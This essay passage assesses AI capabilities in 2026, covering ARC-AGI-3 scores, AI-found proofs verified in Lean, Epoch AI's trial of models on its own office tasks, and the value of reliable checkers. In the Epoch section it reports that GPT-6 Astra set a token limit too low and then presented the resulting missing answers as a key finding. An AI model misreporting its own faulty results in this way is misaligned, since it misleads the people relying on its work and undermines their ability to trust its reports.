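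The more serious doubt is that Astra may have practised on similar games. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising solutions, but developers can see from the 25 public games what kind to expect, and a company could generate thousands like them for reinforcement learning. In an earlier case, in December 2025, ARC Prize found that a model's reasoning used the right colours for the numbers in ARC puzzles although the prompt had never mentioned colours, so the model had evidently seen many such puzzles.

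Such practice matters a great deal under Chollet's definition. A person who meets a game for the first time and an AI that has trained on thousands like it may need the same number of actions, but the AI has had far more relevant experience. People have experience too, often including years of video games. Outsiders can measure how efficiently Astra learns a new game of this type, but because they don't know what it trained on, they can't measure how efficiently it acquired the general skill of playing such games.

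The contest offers some evidence from a system whose workings are public. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It is not trained on the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in its notes. But Frieder built the system for this contest, and one of the selected entries used a model with extra reinforcement learning. The contest's official winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

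ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Chollet reviewed this assessment before publication, so it presumably reflects his view. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were complaining of failures in GPT-6.2 Astra just as it achieved its perfect score. These complaints are anecdotal, but they are compatible with the score, since winning the games does not require holding a conversation or preparing a spreadsheet.

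The history of the ARC-AGI tests supports both sides of the argument. Models had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1 but then scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder described both tests as effectively saturated by the time ARC-AGI-3 began, with scores below 1%. If success on one test had reflected a broad ability to handle new problems, models should have started higher on the next. Sceptics can reasonably argue that developers gave models a separate skill for each test after it appeared.

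But the starting scores are low partly because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. The standard harness also lowered the first scores on ARC-AGI-3. And models are catching up faster. It took them about five years on the first test, about a year on the second and six months on the third. This could be because targeted training has become faster or because models learn new kinds of task more easily.

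ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A low score on the first day will be weak evidence, for the same reason as before. A more informative test would compare successive versions of models that developers finished before they knew the format, with the models' memory intact. If the newer versions did clearly better, targeted practice could not explain the improvement.

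## New mathematics and ordinary office work

In the autumn of 2026, AI models solved several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Their proofs are better evidence of new reasoning than high scores on puzzles of a known type, because no developer can train a model on a solution that nobody has found. In the same months, Epoch AI gave leading models ordinary tasks from its own office, and every result would have needed changes before Epoch AI accepted it.

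### Three mathematical results

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If this is true, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Lowell Schoenfeld worked out an exact limit in 1976. The expected number of primes up to one trillion is about 37.6 billion, and if the hypothesis is true, the actual number differs from that by no more than about 1.1 million.

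Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. His own contribution was large. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that the work took months and that an expert repeatedly guided the model. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

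The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about how closely a fast program can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

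OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

OpenAI's other major result is about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for two tables with n rows each. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected that it could eventually reach 2. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower one. For tables with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n²·²⁵ is a billion, but these formulas leave out constant factors that can make a method slow in practice. Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication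 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since produced their own proofs of the faster method.

People seem to have contributed much less to most of OpenAI's recent mathematics than Alpöge did to his proof. According to the Quanta report, OpenAI released 377 results in October, and most came from a single prompt.

### How a computer checks a proof

The proof-checking software Lean has checked all three results. Proofs in Lean are written as code, and a small part of the software called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier results. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four things to check in a proof of this kind: that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in the kernel.

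The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four checks within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

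In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes separate checks he ran at the University of Waterloo on all 175,187 files. He found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results behind those theorems.

People have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer can't. But once Lean has a definition of the zeta function, the statement takes only a few lines, while the proof takes about 17 million.

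These checks show that the proof is correct but don't explain why it works. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers with help from several AI models. It is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. A much shorter Lean proof, of 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks, so the length of the original doesn't reliably indicate how hard the argument will be to understand.

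For the Unique Games Conjecture, OpenAI released a version of its proof for Lean. It also formalised the 9/4 exponent there.

### Why recall can't explain the proofs

Memorisation cannot explain these proofs, because no proof was known, though it can explain a high score on an old benchmark. The matrix result also contradicts what many experts expected, so a model that repeated the most common opinion would have answered 2.

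The models needed to recall much published work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument for the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A model that can recall all of this literature has an advantage over any one mathematician, and some of its success may come from combining results that no single person had studied together. Combining known results is still reasoning by any ordinary standard, because mathematicians also build new proofs from old theorems.

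The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the results OpenAI obtained from single prompts, because outsiders can't separate Claude's work from Alpöge's guidance. None of the proofs shows how well models do ordinary office work.

### Epoch's test on its own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test that was closer to an ordinary working day. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

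*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

A model may score 65% by meeting the easier items, so the score doesn't mean that it can do two thirds of the job. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean and simple one.

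The most worrying error came from GPT-6 Astra, which had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment had run and produced numbers, so an automatic test might well have passed it. To catch the error, someone had to ask why so many answers were missing.

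Human researchers can make similar mistakes, as Lawsen accused the Apple team of doing in its puzzle study.

Fable 5.1 can make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch now uses AI for at least part of this step in its daily work and has removed the task from the test. Removing such tasks is sensible, but the remaining ones are then always those that models can't yet do, so the average score will understate progress.

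Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. The tasks come from one small research organisation, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of office, but they do show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still need close supervision.

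### Forecasting and "jagged" ability

Astra's misread experiment was a failure of judgment about research. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested a related kind of judgment, the ability to predict scientific advances. The study collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and tested six models, mainly on advances that came after each model's training data ended.

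Given four methods, GPT-5.4 picked the one that had led to an advance 79% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But it was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when predicting whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. For example, it was asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug could strengthen pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because such a specific finding seemed unlikely, but researchers did find it.

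The much older GPT-4o scored 53% on choosing the method and 52% on whether the advance would happen, so only the ability to choose the method seems to have improved. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o's training data ended almost two years earlier, and it had to predict further ahead. When the models had to propose a method, the newer one's answers were far more specific (6.2 out of 10, up from 2.9) but only slightly closer to the method that had worked (3.3, up from 2.2).

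The yes-or-no result may be weak evidence about foresight. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. Some questions differ from a real finding only in a detail, so they may be hard for anyone who doesn't remember the exact paper. The proposed methods are better evidence that models produce plausible scientific ideas more easily than correct ones.

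The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this uneven ability "jagged". Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls the newest models "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition.

Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with lights into a game console, and he could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six playable games on its first try. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to develop one. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before the model could run the business,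 so he never found out whether it would make money.

The model did less well when Mollick asked for an engaging version of a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first website was accurate but joyless. After he complained, it made a childish game in which the visitor had to ring bells. It also explained the poems' rhythm and word choice confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them itself. Mollick wonders whether some of the problems arose because he hadn't said what he wanted.

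Mollick argues that the weaknesses of the best models are now mainly lapses of taste and judgment rather than simple errors or invented facts. Epoch's cluttered chart fits this description. These are his impressions of a few projects he chose himself, but they do show how a model can be both impressive and hard to leave unsupervised.

### What a reliable checker adds

One explanation for the gap between the proofs and the office work is that a computer can check a proof. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds (pass@500) is

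1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

With a reliable checker, a user can find a correct answer among a model's 500 attempts. Without one, the user has to pick an answer blindly, with a 1% chance of being right. The same model can therefore look brilliant or useless depending on whether its answers can be checked.

| Chance of success per attempt | With a perfect checker and 500 attempts | Without a checker |
|---|---|---|
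| 10% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The checker has to be very reliable. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts by the model with a 1% chance of being right, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The checker accepts all 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so about five out of six accepted answers are wrong. A busy manager looking over a report could easily do worse.

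A checker also helps within a single long piece of work. If each statement in a proof of a million statements had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the proof would contain about 100 errors, any of which might ruin it. Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so the model can retry the step before building on it. Astra had no equivalent check when it based a finding on its own faulty experiment.

Mathematics has a further advantage during training, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check. In an office, by contrast, someone has to read the report, notice what is wrong and fix it, which may take nearly as long as writing it. Hong and colleagues suggest that this also explains why AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores would lead people to expect. When work meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and correct the rest.

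### Where this explanation falls short

A checker can only select from the ideas it is given. As the last row of the table shows, more attempts don't help a model that has no chance of success. Before 2026, mathematicians could already have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, but neither they nor earlier models had one to check. Newer models must therefore have become better at finding ideas, or at following up the ideas of someone like Alpöge. The attempts also have to be independent, because 500 attempts are hardly better than one if the model makes the same mistake every time.

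Machine learning research shows that models need more than a clear measure of success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to invent a new training method. It compared their results with a method from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could measure their progress by running experiments, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their best attempts achieved at most 15% of the paper's gain. A likely reason is that each experiment is slow and expensive, so the agents could not test ideas nearly as freely as a model working in Lean. They may also have lacked good ideas. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show which reason matters more.

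A checker is also less useful when failures count. In the video game Slay the Spire, it is clear whether a player has won. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of its runs, while Mantell and Stewart put the best human players at about 85%. If one win is enough, Astra can keep playing until it gets one, but one of those human players would be much more likely to win the next run.

Models have also improved at work judged by people rather than by a program. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth an average of $600 each. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. The best agent's pass rate rose from 2.5% when the test began to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.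 The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the latter figure at 16.1% and reports that the increase took eight months.

If models could improve only where a program can check the answer, this rate should have stayed low. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models, and some of the projects include parts that a program can test, such as web apps. But these factors seem unlikely to explain all of a sixfold increase in work judged by humans. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models therefore seem to improve more slowly when no program can check their answers, but they still improve.

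The famous proofs are also the best results from an unknown number of problems that people and models tried, and nobody announces the failures. In contrast, Epoch's 65% is an average over tasks that Epoch chose in advance, with one attempt at each. A person's best work also looks much better than their average work, so some of the gap would remain even if proofs and office reports were equally easy to check.

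To measure how much of the gap comes from checking, Epoch could give each model 20 attempts at every task and have staff grade them all. If at least one attempt usually met the full standard, the models could already do the work, and the main obstacle would be telling good attempts from bad ones. If all 20 fell short in the same way, as Mollick's experience with the literature course suggests they might, a better way of choosing between them would not help.
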